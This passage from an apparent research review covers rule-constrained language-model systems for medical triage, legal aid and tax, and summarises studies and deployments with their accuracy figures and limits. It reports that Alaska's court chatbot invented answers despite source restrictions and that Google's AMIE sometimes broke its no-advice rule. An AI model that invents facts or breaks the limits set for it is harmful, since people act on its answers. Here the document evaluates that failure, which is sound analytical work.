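GPT-5.4 was only about two points better than Qwen3-8B when it had the whole case, and slightly worse when it had to ask for the details. Some of the failures when models had to ask were format errors, which a developer could probably fix. But Claude completed nearly every conversation and still reached the wrong decision in more than half of them, so format errors don't explain its result.

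In one example, Claude reached the right decision but left out a step, jumped ahead, reversed the order and asked for something unnecessary. A steered interview is designed to prevent these departures from the procedure. Nobody ran one on these cases with these models, so the benchmark shows that the problem exists but not how much a constrained system would help.

Claude's 75% can't be compared with the 96% that MedDEx achieved with Qwen3-8B. Both used the same test cases, but the scoring differed so much that Qwen3-8B working alone scored 61% on one measure and 83% on the other.

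More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Given all the facts, the versions of Qwen3-30B with and without reasoning each reached the correct decision in 63% of cases, but the reasoning version followed the guideline's path less closely. Reasoning did make an enormous difference on the intake protocols, possibly because they mainly required the model to keep track of many simple conditions, whereas the guidelines required it to interpret dense medical text.

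Neither the MedDEx tests nor the 16-model benchmark included the newest models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4). Lu and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 only to draft the code for their rules. Handschuh and colleagues acknowledge that most of their measurements come from one model family, so the limit of about 64 questions may not apply to other families.

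Current models would probably do much better on the protocols that the earlier model failed on. Someone could check this fairly easily by rerunning the 96-question conversations with the same rules in the prompt. Even a perfect score would not show the length at which the new model starts to fail, and the earlier results suggest that it might fail with little warning. Anyone relying on the model alone would have to test it again whenever the rules grew or the provider replaced the model.

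## What have medical systems shown?

Telephone triage is a natural test for constrained systems because triage nurses already follow written protocols. A developer can license those protocols instead of writing new ones, and can compare the software with nurses who use the same protocols.

### How a nurse protocol reaches a recommendation

Each protocol covers one complaint, such as chest pain or an injured ankle. It groups questions by level of care, from calling an ambulance down to staying at home. The nurse starts with the most urgent group and stops at the first "yes" answer, which determines the recommendation.

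One test case for ALLMTS, the triage system by Janiszewski and colleagues, is a 59-year-old woman whose left arm suddenly went weak half an hour ago. She dropped a pan, but her strength came back within five minutes. The right recommendation is to go to the emergency department now. The real protocols are proprietary, so the questions below are invented.

| Level of care | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
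| Call an ambulance | Did an arm or leg suddenly go weak, and is it still weak? | No |
| Go to the emergency department now | Did an arm or leg suddenly go weak today and then recover? | **Yes, so stop here** |
| See a doctor within 24 hours | Has the arm been getting weaker over several days? | Not asked |
| Stay at home | Does the arm only feel tired after unusual exercise? | Not asked |

Brief weakness can be a warning of a stroke, even though the woman feels fine now and would be easy to reassure. The order of the questions ensures that the nurse considers a stroke before anything milder.

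The same rule means a single wrong answer can change the result. A false yes near the top sends the caller to hospital regardless of the other answers, while a missed yes lets the case drop to a less urgent level. If there are 20 questions above the right one and a model has an independent 1% chance of wrongly answering yes to each, it will over-triage about 18% of callers (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18). Each answer therefore has to be far more reliable than the final recommendation needs to be.

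### A model that executes 314 protocols

In October 2026, Janiszewski and colleagues reported results for ALLMTS on 566 notes about invented callers, which had 14 different correct recommendations among them. The model answers the questions in one protocol, and software applies the first-yes rule. Some questions also point to a more suitable protocol. If the first yes is to one of these, the software switches protocols and starts again, up to five times.

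The researchers compared ALLMTS with simpler ways of using the same model, GPT-5.2. In one, the model just read the chosen protocol and then picked a recommendation.

| Method | Correct | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLMTS | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| Model reads the chosen protocol | 90% | 4% | 5% |
| Model searches the web | 50% | 39% | 11% |
| Model alone | 47% | 44% | 10% |

Reading the right protocol raised accuracy by 43 percentage points, and executing it question by question added another five. This fits the earlier tests, in which supplying the rules accounted for much of the benefit. Those five points would still matter to a busy nurse line, because they mean one more correct recommendation for every 20 callers. But all four methods used the model at a low reasoning setting. More reasoning might have helped the model that only read the protocol, as it did in the long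 interviews run by Handschuh and colleagues.

The 47% also understates how well the model alone did. To be counted as correct, it had to guess the publisher's own distinctions, such as whether a patient should *call* or *see* a doctor within 24 hours. With only five broad levels of urgency to choose from, it got 67% right. On the same five levels, the model that read the protocol got 94% and ALLMTS got 96%. Executing the protocol instead of having the model read it therefore adds only about two points if the broad level is all that matters.

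Most of the unguided model's mistakes were over-triage, and a service that over-triaged 44% of its callers would overwhelm the hospitals it was meant to protect.

Asking the model again would not have fixed these mistakes. Janiszewski and colleagues ran 50 of the cases ten times each, using the five broad levels. ALLMTS got 47 cases right on every run, and it got no case wrong on every run. The model alone got 28 right every time and 12 wrong every time. Its recommendation changed between runs in 20% of cases, compared with 12% for the model that read the protocol and 6% for ALLMTS.

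Five expert triage nurses chose the correct recommendation 94.4% of the time on the same 50 cases. In a single run with the detailed recommendations, ALLMTS got 98% right and the model that read the protocol got 94%. A gap of four percentage points is only two cases, so the result is consistent with ALLMTS being as good as the nurses but doesn't show that it is better. The nurses also worked from finished notes and couldn't question callers, which is a large part of their job.

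### A test written from its own answers

The company that owns the protocols also wrote the test cases. Its staff designed each case to trigger one particular question in one protocol. A language model drafted the cases, two nurse editors reviewed them, and the panel of nurses checked those that remained. The notes therefore tend to contain the facts needed to answer the protocol's question, in a form that makes the answer clear.

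Janiszewski and colleagues acknowledge this circularity. Like other tests built from a tree, this one measures how well the software follows the rules, not whether the rules give the right advice. It also can't show whether a hurried nurse's note would contain enough information to apply those rules.

ALLMTS got 41% right on an older set of 43 cases and 58% on another older set of 37, both written by other researchers. Clinical experts judged that many of these cases lacked detail, and that a nurse would have needed to ask another question before choosing a recommendation.

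This explanation is more reassuring for the first set than for the second. In the first, more than half of the errors occurred when ALLMTS found no "yes" anywhere and returned no recommendation. A service could hand those callers to a nurse. In the second, most errors were definite recommendations at the wrong level. Because of the closed-world assumption, a nurse could not tell from such a result that the note had too little detail.

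Janiszewski and colleagues report no score for the unguided model on these older cases, so we don't know whether ALLMTS lost its advantage on them or every method would have struggled.

### When doctors disagree about the right answer

Verily, a health technology company owned by Alphabet, tested a language model that questions the patient, recommends a level of care and gives free-form advice. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* (Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes no decision tree behind the model, so it is not grouped here with ALLMTS. The study used a published set of nurse protocols, but only to create its 772 cases.

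The product under-triaged 6.9% of urgent cases and 18.4% of non-urgent cases, missing the company's targets for both. It over-triaged 11.0% of non-urgent cases, well within the 30% target.

How Verily chose the correct answers is more relevant to decision trees than the product's scores are. Several physicians judged each case independently, and Verily counted the most common answer as correct. The published figures imply that the physicians were unanimous in 409 of 770 cases, or 53%. For patients who could stay at home, they were unanimous in 5 of 59 cases. Of the 312 cases that all the physicians judged urgent, the product under-triaged 3.

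No decision tree could score near 100% against every one of those physicians. ALLMTS could reach 95% because the protocol defined the correct answer. That is the right standard for a nurse line that has promised to follow the protocol. But a patient would want to know how often good doctors would agree with the protocol, which the test doesn't measure.

### Flowcharts that patients answer in their own words

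Unlike ALLMTS, which works from a nurse's note, the system in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Health* in 2026) talks to the patient directly. It uses 100 flowcharts from the American Medical Association's 2011 family medical guide. One model call selects a flowchart, another interprets each answer, and a third rewords the next question in friendly language.

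The system chose the right flowchart for 84.66% of 2,000 opening statements, such as a complaint of a stomach ache lasting a few hours. Many errors involved symptoms that occur together, like chest pain and shortness of breath. The right flowchart was among the top three search results 95.29% of the time, so Liu and colleagues suggest showing patients those three as well. Patients would then have to choose between possibilities, which the participants in Bean and colleagues' study did badly.

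Once it had the right flowchart, the system handled 99.10% of 37,200 simulated answers correctly. For each answer, the model records whether the patient addressed the question, whether the answer was yes or no, and whether the patient sounded unsure. The system moves on only after a definite yes or no, and otherwise it asks again. Liu and colleagues counted a failure only when the system moved on with a wrong answer, so asking again counted as correct even if the model had recorded the wrong answer.

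| Simulated answer | Moved on correctly | Held back | Moved on wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief ("Nope") | 96.9% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Detailed | 96.9% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| Hedged ("I doubt it, but I guess it's possible") | 23.5% | 76.2% | 0.3% |
| Neither yes nor no | None | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Holding back is sensible, because a wrong turn in a flowchart can lead to dangerous advice. But it means that the 99.10% measures safety more than progress. A patient who hedges would have to answer again about three times out of four. The flowcharts have no branch for someone who still doesn't know, so a patient who can't tell whether a pain comes and goes could get stuck. Liu and colleagues propose adding such branches, which could lead to a different question or to a clinician.

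Combining the two headline figures, if a flowchart takes five answers and the errors are independent, the system will choose the right flowchart and follow it without error in about 81% of cases (0.8466 × 0.991⁵). Choosing the wrong flowchart is the bigger danger, because the system can follow it perfectly and still give the wrong advice. The system cannot yet detect this mistake.

Language models wrote all the patients' statements and answers. The system found the right flowchart for 91% of the statements by GPT-4o but only 80% of those by a small Gemini model, whose statements tended to be vaguer. Real patients' statements may be vaguer still. The system itself ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, so a current one might well do better on both sets.

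### What happened with real patients

No published trial seems to have tested whether a language model tied to a decision tree gives real patients correct advice. The nearest evidence comes from systems that share part of this design.

Infermedica, a company that makes symptom checkers, added a language model to its existing software to translate patients' words into symptoms the software recognises. The software uses probabilities rather than a decision tree, linking more than 900 diseases to 1,800 symptoms and 340 risk factors. It chooses the question that should be most informative and calculates how urgent the case is. Nobody could read every possible interview in advance, as a lawyer can with the deposit tree, but the language model does not choose the recommendation.

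*Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* (Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues, 2026) compared Infermedica's chatbot with the company's older questionnaire, which uses the same medical software. The Infermedica team studied 116,890 completed sessions on the company's public website between January and August 2025. Visitors chose which tool to use.

| | Chatbot | Questionnaire |
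|---|---|---|
| Finished the interview | 54% | 73% |
| Median time | 8 min 21 s | 4 min 25 s |
| Symptoms and risk factors recorded (median) | 36 | 32 |
| Answered a question about what they would do next | 31% | 6% |
| Of those told to stay at home, intended to | 85% | 62% |
| Of those told to call an ambulance, intended to | 12% | 5% |

Letting people talk freely produced a little more information but took almost twice as long, and nearly half of the people gave up. Some of the extra information came from an open question, not included in the questionnaire, about recent changes in the person's life.

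The last row is the most worrying, because only 39 of the 339 chatbot users who were told to call an ambulance and answered the follow-up question said they would. Some visitors were probably trying out the website, and the people who answered may not be typical users. Still, these figures suggest that a single clear conclusion is often not enough when the advice is frightening or expensive to follow.

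The study can't measure accuracy, because nobody established what was wrong with the visitors. In an internal check, about 73% of the medical terms the language model extracted from 2,500 messages were correct. That is a high error rate for extracting terms, even if later questions correct some of the mistakes. On 120 written cases, the chatbot did about as well as the questionnaire. Infermedica's *Launching Conversational Triage*, a company announcement from April 2025, adds that GPT-4o over-triaged those cases 10 percentage points more often. GPT-4o asked 7.1 questions on average, while the chatbot asked 18.0. This supports the idea that a free-form model stops asking too early, but the company ran the test on its own product.

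### A chatbot that must not give advice

One version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, questions the patient but may not offer a diagnosis or suggest treatment. A second model checks every reply for such advice and rewrites any that contain it. AMIE then drafts a medical note and a message to the patient, and a physician edits them and decides whether to send the message.

The system's questions and conclusion don't come from a decision tree, so it gives free-form advice with a filter and a compulsory hand-over. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested it with actors playing patients in 60 scenarios. Nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care physicians did the same job under the same restriction.

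The chatbot kept to the restriction in 90.0% of consultations, compared with 71.7% for the physicians and 91.7% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. An instruction not to give advice is evidently hard to follow when a worried patient asks for it, and a second model with a written definition of "advice" did not catch every case. A steered interview would avoid most of this problem because the dialogue model only has to word the next question.

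The results on danger signs support using a checklist more strongly. Each scenario had ten warning symptoms that the interviewer should cover. The chatbot covered 64.2% of them, and the two groups of clinicians covered 40.0% and 51.7%. A program that worked through the right list would have covered them all, but it would first have had to identify which list applied, and Liu and colleagues found that step the hardest.

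The final check by physicians was also imperfect. Their edits improved the chatbot's diagnoses in less than 7% of scenarios and made them worse in 21.7%. Vedadi and colleagues point out that the set-up was unfamiliar to the clinicians and probably underestimates their performance.

Real patients have used AMIE, but not the restricted version. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients of a Boston clinic talked to AMIE up to five days before an appointment. A physician watched each conversation live and never had to stop one for safety reasons. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%.

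This is encouraging, but it provides little evidence about triage, because clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. There was also no comparison group. Clinicians returned 60 surveys, and in 16 of them they reported that they had not had a chance to read the conversation before the appointment. This is a practical problem for any system that ends in a hand-over.

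Larger trials of free-form models exist or are under way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 2,069 patients, but the chatbot prepared them for specialist appointments rather than deciding how urgently they needed care. *Google, Health Systems Collaborate on Evidence-Based AI* (American Hospital Association, 2026) reports that Google announced a nationwide randomised study with the telemedicine company Included Health in February 2026.

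### Decision trees without a language model

The strongest evidence that a decision tree can change medical care comes from a trial in Tanzania that didn't use a language model. The trial tested ePOCT+, a decision tree on a tablet that prompts clinicians to check a sick child's symptoms and run simple tests, then proposes a diagnosis and treatment. In *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 20 health facilities to use ePOCT+ and 20 to continue as usual. The trial included 44,306 consultations.

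Clinicians prescribed antibiotics at 23.2% of first visits in facilities that used ePOCT+, compared with 70.1% in the other facilities. A week later, 3.7% of children in the ePOCT+ facilities had not improved or had gone to hospital unexpectedly, compared with 3.8% elsewhere. About a quarter of the children in the ePOCT+ facilities did not get care guided by the tool. When Tan and colleagues assumed that all of those children had received antibiotics, the reduction in prescribing was still 34 percentage points.

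Along with the decision tree, the facilities received a blood test that helps identify serious infections, a device for measuring oxygen, and regular feedback on how their prescribing compared with others'. The trial can't separate the effects of these measures. Tan and colleagues also note that similar tools in Nigeria, Afghanistan, Burkina Faso, South Africa and Uganda produced smaller reductions or none.

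An earlier Tanzanian trial is more informative about the tree itself, because it compared two electronic decision trees in 3,739 children with fever. *A novel electronic algorithm using host biomarker point-of-care tests* (2017) reports that the newer tree led to 43% fewer treatment failures than one based on international guidelines, and antibiotic prescriptions were 11% rather than 30%. Both groups of clinicians followed explicit rules on a screen, so the improvement must have come from better rules and the extra tests they called for. Even a system that executed a mediocre tree perfectly would have had worse results with these children.

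Clinicians can also skip what a tree tells them to check. In another randomised trial of ePOCT+, observers counted how many of 14 important symptoms and signs clinicians assessed in young children. Clinicians assessed an average of 46% with the tool and 26% without it, according to *The impact of interventions to modify antibiotic use in children*, a 2026 review. *A cluster randomized trial assessing the effect of a digital health algorithm*, which reports the trial, describes the improvement as moderate, with much room for further improvement. A steered interview would prevent skipped questions, but a language model can't do physical checks such as counting a child's breaths.

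A recent trial in Kenya allows a rough comparison between ePOCT+ and free-form help for clinicians. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports on 9,691 patients in 2025, whose clinicians worked with or without a language model in the medical record system. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. ePOCT+ did not improve recovery either, but it did stop clinicians prescribing a drug that most of the children did not need. A rule may be particularly useful for this, because an anxious parent gives a clinician a reason to prescribe but does not affect what the rule recommends.

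### What medical-device rules require

Regulators mainly consider what software is for and how much harm it could do, not whether it contains a decision tree. Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa, but it is in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. In all three classes, an independent body must assess the manufacturer's evidence before the product goes on sale.

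Marecka and colleagues report that Infermedica's questionnaire is registered as a class IIb medical device. The chatbot uses the same medical software and knowledge but had no certificate at launch, so Infermedica could offer it in the EU only as part of a usability study. Approval of the rules did not cover the language model placed in front of them. This seems right, given how many mistakes a model can make when reading what users write.

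Under American law, some software that supports clinicians has not counted as a medical device since 2016, provided that the clinicians can review the basis for each recommendation and don't have to rely mainly on the software. A system like ALLMTS, which gives a nurse the question and answer behind each recommendation, can meet this condition more easily than a model that gives only its conclusion. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly.

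However, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally doesn't enforce its device requirements for patient software that it treats as a low-risk "general wellness" product. According to Marecka and colleagues, the FDA treats Infermedica's questionnaire this way. The same questionnaire therefore needs an independent assessment in Europe but not in the United States, where patients can't assume that a regulator has checked a symptom checker's rules.

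## What have legal systems shown?

People with legal problems often work through a guided interview alone because they have no lawyer, whereas in telephone triage a nurse takes the caller through the protocol. *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions* (Steenhuis and Harvey, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of litigants in American civil courts represent themselves. Legal-aid offices help people on low incomes for free, but callers may wait on hold for hours to find out whether an office will take their case. Suffolk Law's *Stewards of Dignity* (2026), an account of a conference on the problem, reports one speaker's estimate that the United States has 1.3 million lawyers for 260 million legal problems.

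### How an interview fills in a court form

Many legal interviews run on docassemble, free software created and maintained by Jonathan Pyle, an attorney at Philadelphia Legal Assistance. Suffolk University Law School in Boston uses it for Court Forms Online, which helps more than 30,000 people a year complete and file legal forms.

A Docassemble interview consists of a blank form and a set of questions whose answers each provide one or more facts. The software works backwards from the form, much as MYCIN worked backwards from a conclusion. Suppose a small-claims form needs the sum that a tenant is claiming, defined in the interview as the deposit less any permitted deductions. The software has no figure for the deposit, so it displays the question about it. To work out the deductions, it then displays a question about whether the landlord sent a list of them. If the tenant answers no, it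 skips the questions about the items on the list. Once every box has a value, the software produces the completed form for the tenant to check and sign.

Some interviews also let people file the form. When Massachusetts began letting people seal eviction records in May 2025, Suffolk students and the state's Trial Court built an interview for the petition, according to the State Justice Institute. People can send the finished petition straight to the court.

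None of this requires a language model, but users have to understand the questions. Steenhuis and Harvey cite research in which users of court triage tools often struggled with legal terms and didn't understand why they were being asked sensitive questions. A model could explain the questions or take the answers from users' own accounts of their situation.

### Information or advice?

American states forbid people without a law licence to give legal advice, and in many states doing so is a crime. Giving legal *information* is generally allowed. *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) shows how small the difference between the two can be. Under Texas guidance for court staff, a clerk may explain how to file a small-claims action but not whether it would be better than an ordinary civil action. A clerk may help someone find the divorce forms but may not tell them whether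 to list a gift from their parents as separate property. In 1966 a Connecticut court found that even a published booklet about trusts and taxes counted as legal advice.

The distinction between legal information and legal advice is awkward for a decision tree, because the tree's conclusion applies the law to one person's facts. "A landlord must return the deposit within 30 days" is information, but a conclusion such as "Reclaim the whole deposit" looks like advice, even though everyone who gives the same answers gets the same conclusion.

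Cheong and colleagues asked 20 legal experts, 12 of them attorneys, how a language model should respond when a member of the public asks for legal advice. In workshops in August 2023, the experts read realistic questions about matters such as divorce, housing and arrest. They chose among seven kinds of reply, ranging from a content warning to a recommended action. Most preferred replies that gave relevant information without a verdict. Nobody chose the content warning, and few chose the recommended action.

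The experts were most interested in having the model ask follow-up questions, since lawyers spend much of a first meeting finding out what happened. They therefore liked the questions in a steered interview more than its conclusion. One attorney thought even narrowing down the facts and applying rules to them went too far: "You're starting to make the AI become your lawyer."

Some of the experts' objections concerned the accuracy of 2023 models and are weaker now, but others do not depend on accuracy. A client can hold a lawyer liable for negligent advice, and a court normally can't make the lawyer disclose their conversations. The experts pointed out that chatbot users lacked both protections. But the study included no clients, who might well accept a verdict from a chatbot if their alternative is no advice.

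### Screening tenants in Missouri

Legal-aid offices can use a model for the narrower task of telling people whether they are likely to qualify for help. In *Getting in the Door*, Steenhuis and Westermann (2024) describe a tool they piloted with four offices in Missouri. It ran on docassemble and took tenants about five minutes. Callers heard about it while on hold.

Ordinary code checked the tenant's location and the requirements of federal law. Each office also had its own list of the housing cases it accepted, which could change from week to week as grants began and ended. Steenhuis and Westermann put this list in the prompt unchanged, rather than turning it into a tree, and added the tenant's description of the problem. GPT-4-turbo either gave a verdict or asked a follow-up question, up to ten times. The tenant then saw a cautious result, such as "you probably qualify", and the office's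 phone number.

To test this second step, the researchers prepared 16 tenants' stories and decided how each of three offices should respond, which made 48 cases. They ran these cases on eight models, five of which are shown in the table.

| Model | Correct response | Eligible tenants accepted | Ineligible tenants turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 81% | 89% | 76% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 83% | 64% |
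| GPT-4o | 65% | 94% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 60% | 100% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 94% | 28% |

The researchers' main measure was the F1 score, which falls when a model gives wrong verdicts or misses right ones. The eight models scored between 0.56 and 0.82, where 1 is perfect. GPT-4-turbo scored highest, probably because the researchers had refined the prompt on it. The models and their scores are now out of date.

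The direction of the errors is more useful. Across all eight models, there were 83 unnecessary questions, 49 wrong acceptances and only 3 wrong denials. Steenhuis and Westermann wrote the prompt to produce this pattern, which seems right because a wrongly rejected tenant may never call and could lose a home, whereas a wrong acceptance wastes a phone call. However, the models together turned away only 44% of the ineligible tenants, which limits how much the tool can shorten the queue.

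One office took deposit disputes only if more than $300 was at stake, but GPT-4-turbo overlooked the limit. Code could easily enforce that limit every time and leave the model to judge vaguer criteria, such as how badly a flat needs repairs.

The model also asked too few questions. In 11 longer conversations, the simulated tenant revealed the facts a few at a time. A managing attorney at one of the offices judged the outcome correct in eight of them, but found that in seven the model had failed to ask questions that would have improved the interview.

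### What legal-aid groups have deployed since

Suffolk's Legal Innovation and Technology Lab has since put a classifier called FETCH into use at two organisations. The Oregon State Bar uses it to refer people to lawyers online, and the Virginia Legal Aid Society uses it when people phone for help. *That's So FETCH* (Steenhuis, 2025) reports that the Bar handles about 100,000 enquiries a year and the Society about 18,000 calls.

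In FETCH, an applicant describes a legal problem, and three inexpensive language models, a keyword search and an older classifier vote on which of 244 categories it belongs to. The applicant sees the top two. If the vote is not decisive, FETCH shows up to three follow-up questions. The categories are fixed, as in any reading step, but the language models write the questions without following a decision tree. In Oregon, anyone FETCH screens out can call a member of staff.

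On 419 real enquiries, FETCH scored 97.37% and GPT-5 alone scored 96.66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The scoring was generous, because FETCH had two guesses and got half credit for the right broad area. Staff had also labelled about 300 of the enquiries only by broad area, of which there were 15. Still, the enquiries were real people's descriptions, misspellings included, so they test reading better than most of the medical tests do.

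Writing good questions was harder than classifying the answers. Steenhuis and Harvey found that inexpensive models wrote poor questions for FETCH, and that rewording the prompt did not solve the problem. Adding GPT-5 helped, but its questions still drew out the facts of some kinds of case better than others. This mattered in areas such as domestic violence. In one test scenario, a person asks how to separate from a partner and doesn't mention that the partner has cut off their access to money. Steenhuis and Harvey suggest asking everyone a fixed set of screening questions in such areas.

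Fixed questions help only after someone has recognised what kind of case it is. One author recalls an early client who swore that a voodoo doll was harming her. Further questions revealed that a housemate was threatening her with violence, and the author helped her get a restraining order. An intake system could easily have classified her first statement as not a legal problem.

The Litigant Portal, which the nonprofit Free Law Project is building with courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota, comes closer to a full constrained system. Its decision trees cover evictions, traffic tickets and name changes. Users can click through the steps or talk to an AI assistant that draws on the same court-provided content. *A Summer of Site Visits* (Frank, 2026) describes how more than ten experts in Phoenix spent most of a workday on the traffic tree. They replaced "guilty" with "responsible", the word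 people will hear in an Arizona court, and worked out what should happen when someone has lost the ticket.

An assistant that has the same content as a decision tree won't necessarily follow its branches. The portal's design lets the courts test this easily by putting the same case through the buttons and the assistant and comparing the results.

*Stewards of Dignity* mentions My Reply, a tool from the University of Maine that reads a tenant's eviction papers, looks for up to 140 defences and drafts an answer to the court. Students at Stanford Law School (2026) worked on five prototypes with three legal-aid groups, but none was ready for wide release by summer 2026.

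### JusticeBot and the meaning of "frequently"

JusticeBot is a guided interview about housing law in Quebec, and it leaves the difficult judgements to the user. Researchers at the Université de Montréal launched it in July 2021 with the help of the province's housing tribunal. In *JusticeBot*, Westermann and Benyekhlef (2023) describe a landlord whose tenant keeps paying late. Under Quebec law, the landlord can end the lease if the tenant is "frequently" late and this causes serious harm, but the law doesn't define "frequently".

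JusticeBot asks the landlord to decide whether the tenant's record meets this description, whereas a steered interview would leave that to a judge model. To help the landlord decide, JusticeBot shows short summaries of earlier cases. One judge decided that seven late payments in 12 months were frequent, and another decided that two in three months were not. The landlord compares these cases with the tenant's record and answers yes or no. At the end, JusticeBot tells the landlord that they *may* have the right to end the lease, and that in similar cases some judges ended it while others ordered the tenant to pay on the first of the month.

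JusticeBot therefore gives legal information rather than legal advice, and the user can see exactly what the answer is based on. Reading the cases takes effort, though, and an angry landlord is unlikely to read them impartially.

In 2023, JusticeBot's decision tree contained 127 criteria and 146 conclusions. By May of that year, people had used it more than 20,000 times, and almost 90% of them had come from the tribunal's website. But over a 60-day period, 52% of tenants and 52% of landlords chose "Other" when JusticeBot asked what their problem was. Either the tree did not cover their problem or they did not recognise it in the list. A classifier like FETCH could help people who overlooked the right option, but the tree would need new branches for problems it did not cover.

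JusticeBot was used 20,000 times, but only 35 people answered the survey at the end. Of these, 63% said it had given them the information they needed to understand their situation, and 89% would recommend it. With so few answers, the survey is weak evidence about the typical user.

### A chat interface for a rule engine

*ALEXChat* (Billi, Parenti and colleagues, 2025) adds a language model to Crossjustice, an existing rule-based system that covers the rights of suspects and accused people under several European Union directives and the national laws that implement them. Crossjustice users normally select the facts of a case from a list. ALEXChat lets them describe the case in a conversation instead.

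The conversation has five phases. ALEXChat first collects the facts and passes them to the rule engine. It then presents the rights that apply under European law and explains on request why each one applies. Next, it reports how a particular country has implemented those rights and whether its law falls short. Finally, it lists further facts that, if true, would make other rights apply. This last phase is a sensible way to handle missing information, because a suspect may not have known that those facts mattered.

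In ALEXChat, Billi and colleagues require all the legal content to come from the rule engine. They found that the model made fewer errors in reporting the engine's results when they wrote the instructions for each task separately from those for the conversation. They give no error rate or user numbers, so the paper doesn't show how well the design works.

### Alaska's probate assistant

Alaska's courts set out to build a chatbot for probate, the process of transferring a dead person's property. They wanted it to give the kind of help staff give on the courts' free family-law helpline. They expected the work to take three months, but it took more than 15, according to NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn’t go smoothly* (2026).

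The Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA) searches the court system's probate documents and composes free-form advice using only those sources, without a decision tree.

The restriction did not hold in testing. When the team asked an early version where to get legal help, it suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. A consultant on the project told NBC News that the team had trouble with made-up answers whichever model it used. Like New York's MyCity chatbot, AVA could give false answers despite having official information to draw on. The team also removed AVA's condolences after testers complained that it kept offering them.

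The team wrote 91 test questions, such as which form to use to transfer a dead relative's car. Staff had to check every answer themselves, which took so long that they cut the list to 16. The 16 included questions that AVA had previously got wrong, complicated questions, and questions that people were likely to ask often.

Sixteen questions are too few to show that a chatbot is reliable. If AVA got a random 3% of questions wrong, it would still have a 61% chance of passing a 16-question test (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61), compared with 6% for a 91-question test. Difficult questions are more likely to expose a fault. But the team needed a test that was practical to repeat, because the developer expects to rerun the checks as AI companies retire old models. A tree that answered the car question would need rechecking only when the law or the form changed.

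Stacey Marz, the administrative director of Alaska's courts, said that AVA had to be completely accurate because people would act on its answers. The team eventually gave up the goal of matching human staff. It released AVA in January 2026 (*Court Leader's Advantage* podcast, 17 February 2026) with a warning to users because, according to Thomson Reuters, it could not guarantee perfect answers.

A tree would not necessarily have been quicker. Somebody would have had to write and check one for every common probate problem, and the helpline staff AVA was meant to imitate can respond to situations nobody planned for. A tree seems better for questions like the one about the car, which have a settled answer once the court knows a few facts.

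### Better answers or better outcomes?

None of these projects shows that someone won a case or kept a home because of a constrained system. The Missouri and FETCH figures measure whether a model gave the right response or category, and Steenhuis notes that the FETCH study did not measure whether faster referral improved outcomes. Court Forms Online's 30,000 users a year are good evidence that guided interviews help people with paperwork, but a court can still reject a well-completed petition.

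A correct conclusion may also be of little use once someone reaches the courtroom. In Columbus, Ohio, Frank watched tenants arrive for eviction hearings. Legal aid was just outside the door and court guides were nearby, but many tenants still didn't know where to stand, what their options were, or whether they could bring up the mould in their flat.

The nearest thing to evidence about outcomes concerns criminal records. Hsu (2026) reports in *This lawyer believes in second chances. Now AI is providing a boost* that an AI-powered app from the nonprofit Rasa Legal is helping eligible people clear their records faster than ever before. A cleared record is a legal outcome that can help someone get a job. But the report doesn't compare the app with a similar service that lacks AI, or show whether explicit rules decide who is eligible.

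Courts could produce better evidence fairly easily, since they already record who wins. A court could offer an interview to a random half of tenants facing eviction and compare their results with those of the other half.

Some of the people who most need help would not use such a tool. Courts issue default judgments against people who never respond to a claim. *Stewards of Dignity* reports a finding by Daniel Bernal of Stanford that 26% of default judgments in Los Angeles debt cases contained errors that should have blocked them. An interview for defendants can't help someone who doesn't open the letter, but a court clerk with a checklist could catch such errors before the judge signs.

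## What have tax systems shown?

A tax return usually has one right answer, so tax software is easier to evaluate than a guided interview meant to help someone keep a home. Tax also suits explicit rules because employers and banks already supply many of the figures, and much of the remaining work is arithmetic and looking up thresholds.

These advantages disappear when the tax depends on a judgement about someone's life or business. Whether a worker is an employee or an independent contractor depends partly on how much control the company has over the work, and no single fact decides it. Someone who lives in two countries may have to show which one is home. A company that reorganises may have to show that it had a business purpose besides saving tax. A tree can include the question "Is this worker an employee?", but the taxpayer still has to make the judgement needed to answer it.

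*Reasoning over Legal Texts Using Large Language Models and Automated Reasoning* (Praher, Szasz-Revai and Windsteiger, 2026) describes a prototype for tax rules on the prices that divisions of an international company charge each other, an area that requires many such judgements. Under one rule, a deal inside the company is comparable to a deal between independent firms if no difference between them could "materially affect" the price, or if accurate adjustments can remove the effect. A language model turns the rule into a logical formula, which an expert must approve before the software uses it. The software can then combine the two conditions without error, but somebody still has to decide which differences are material. The project has no results yet.

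### Translating a tax case into logic

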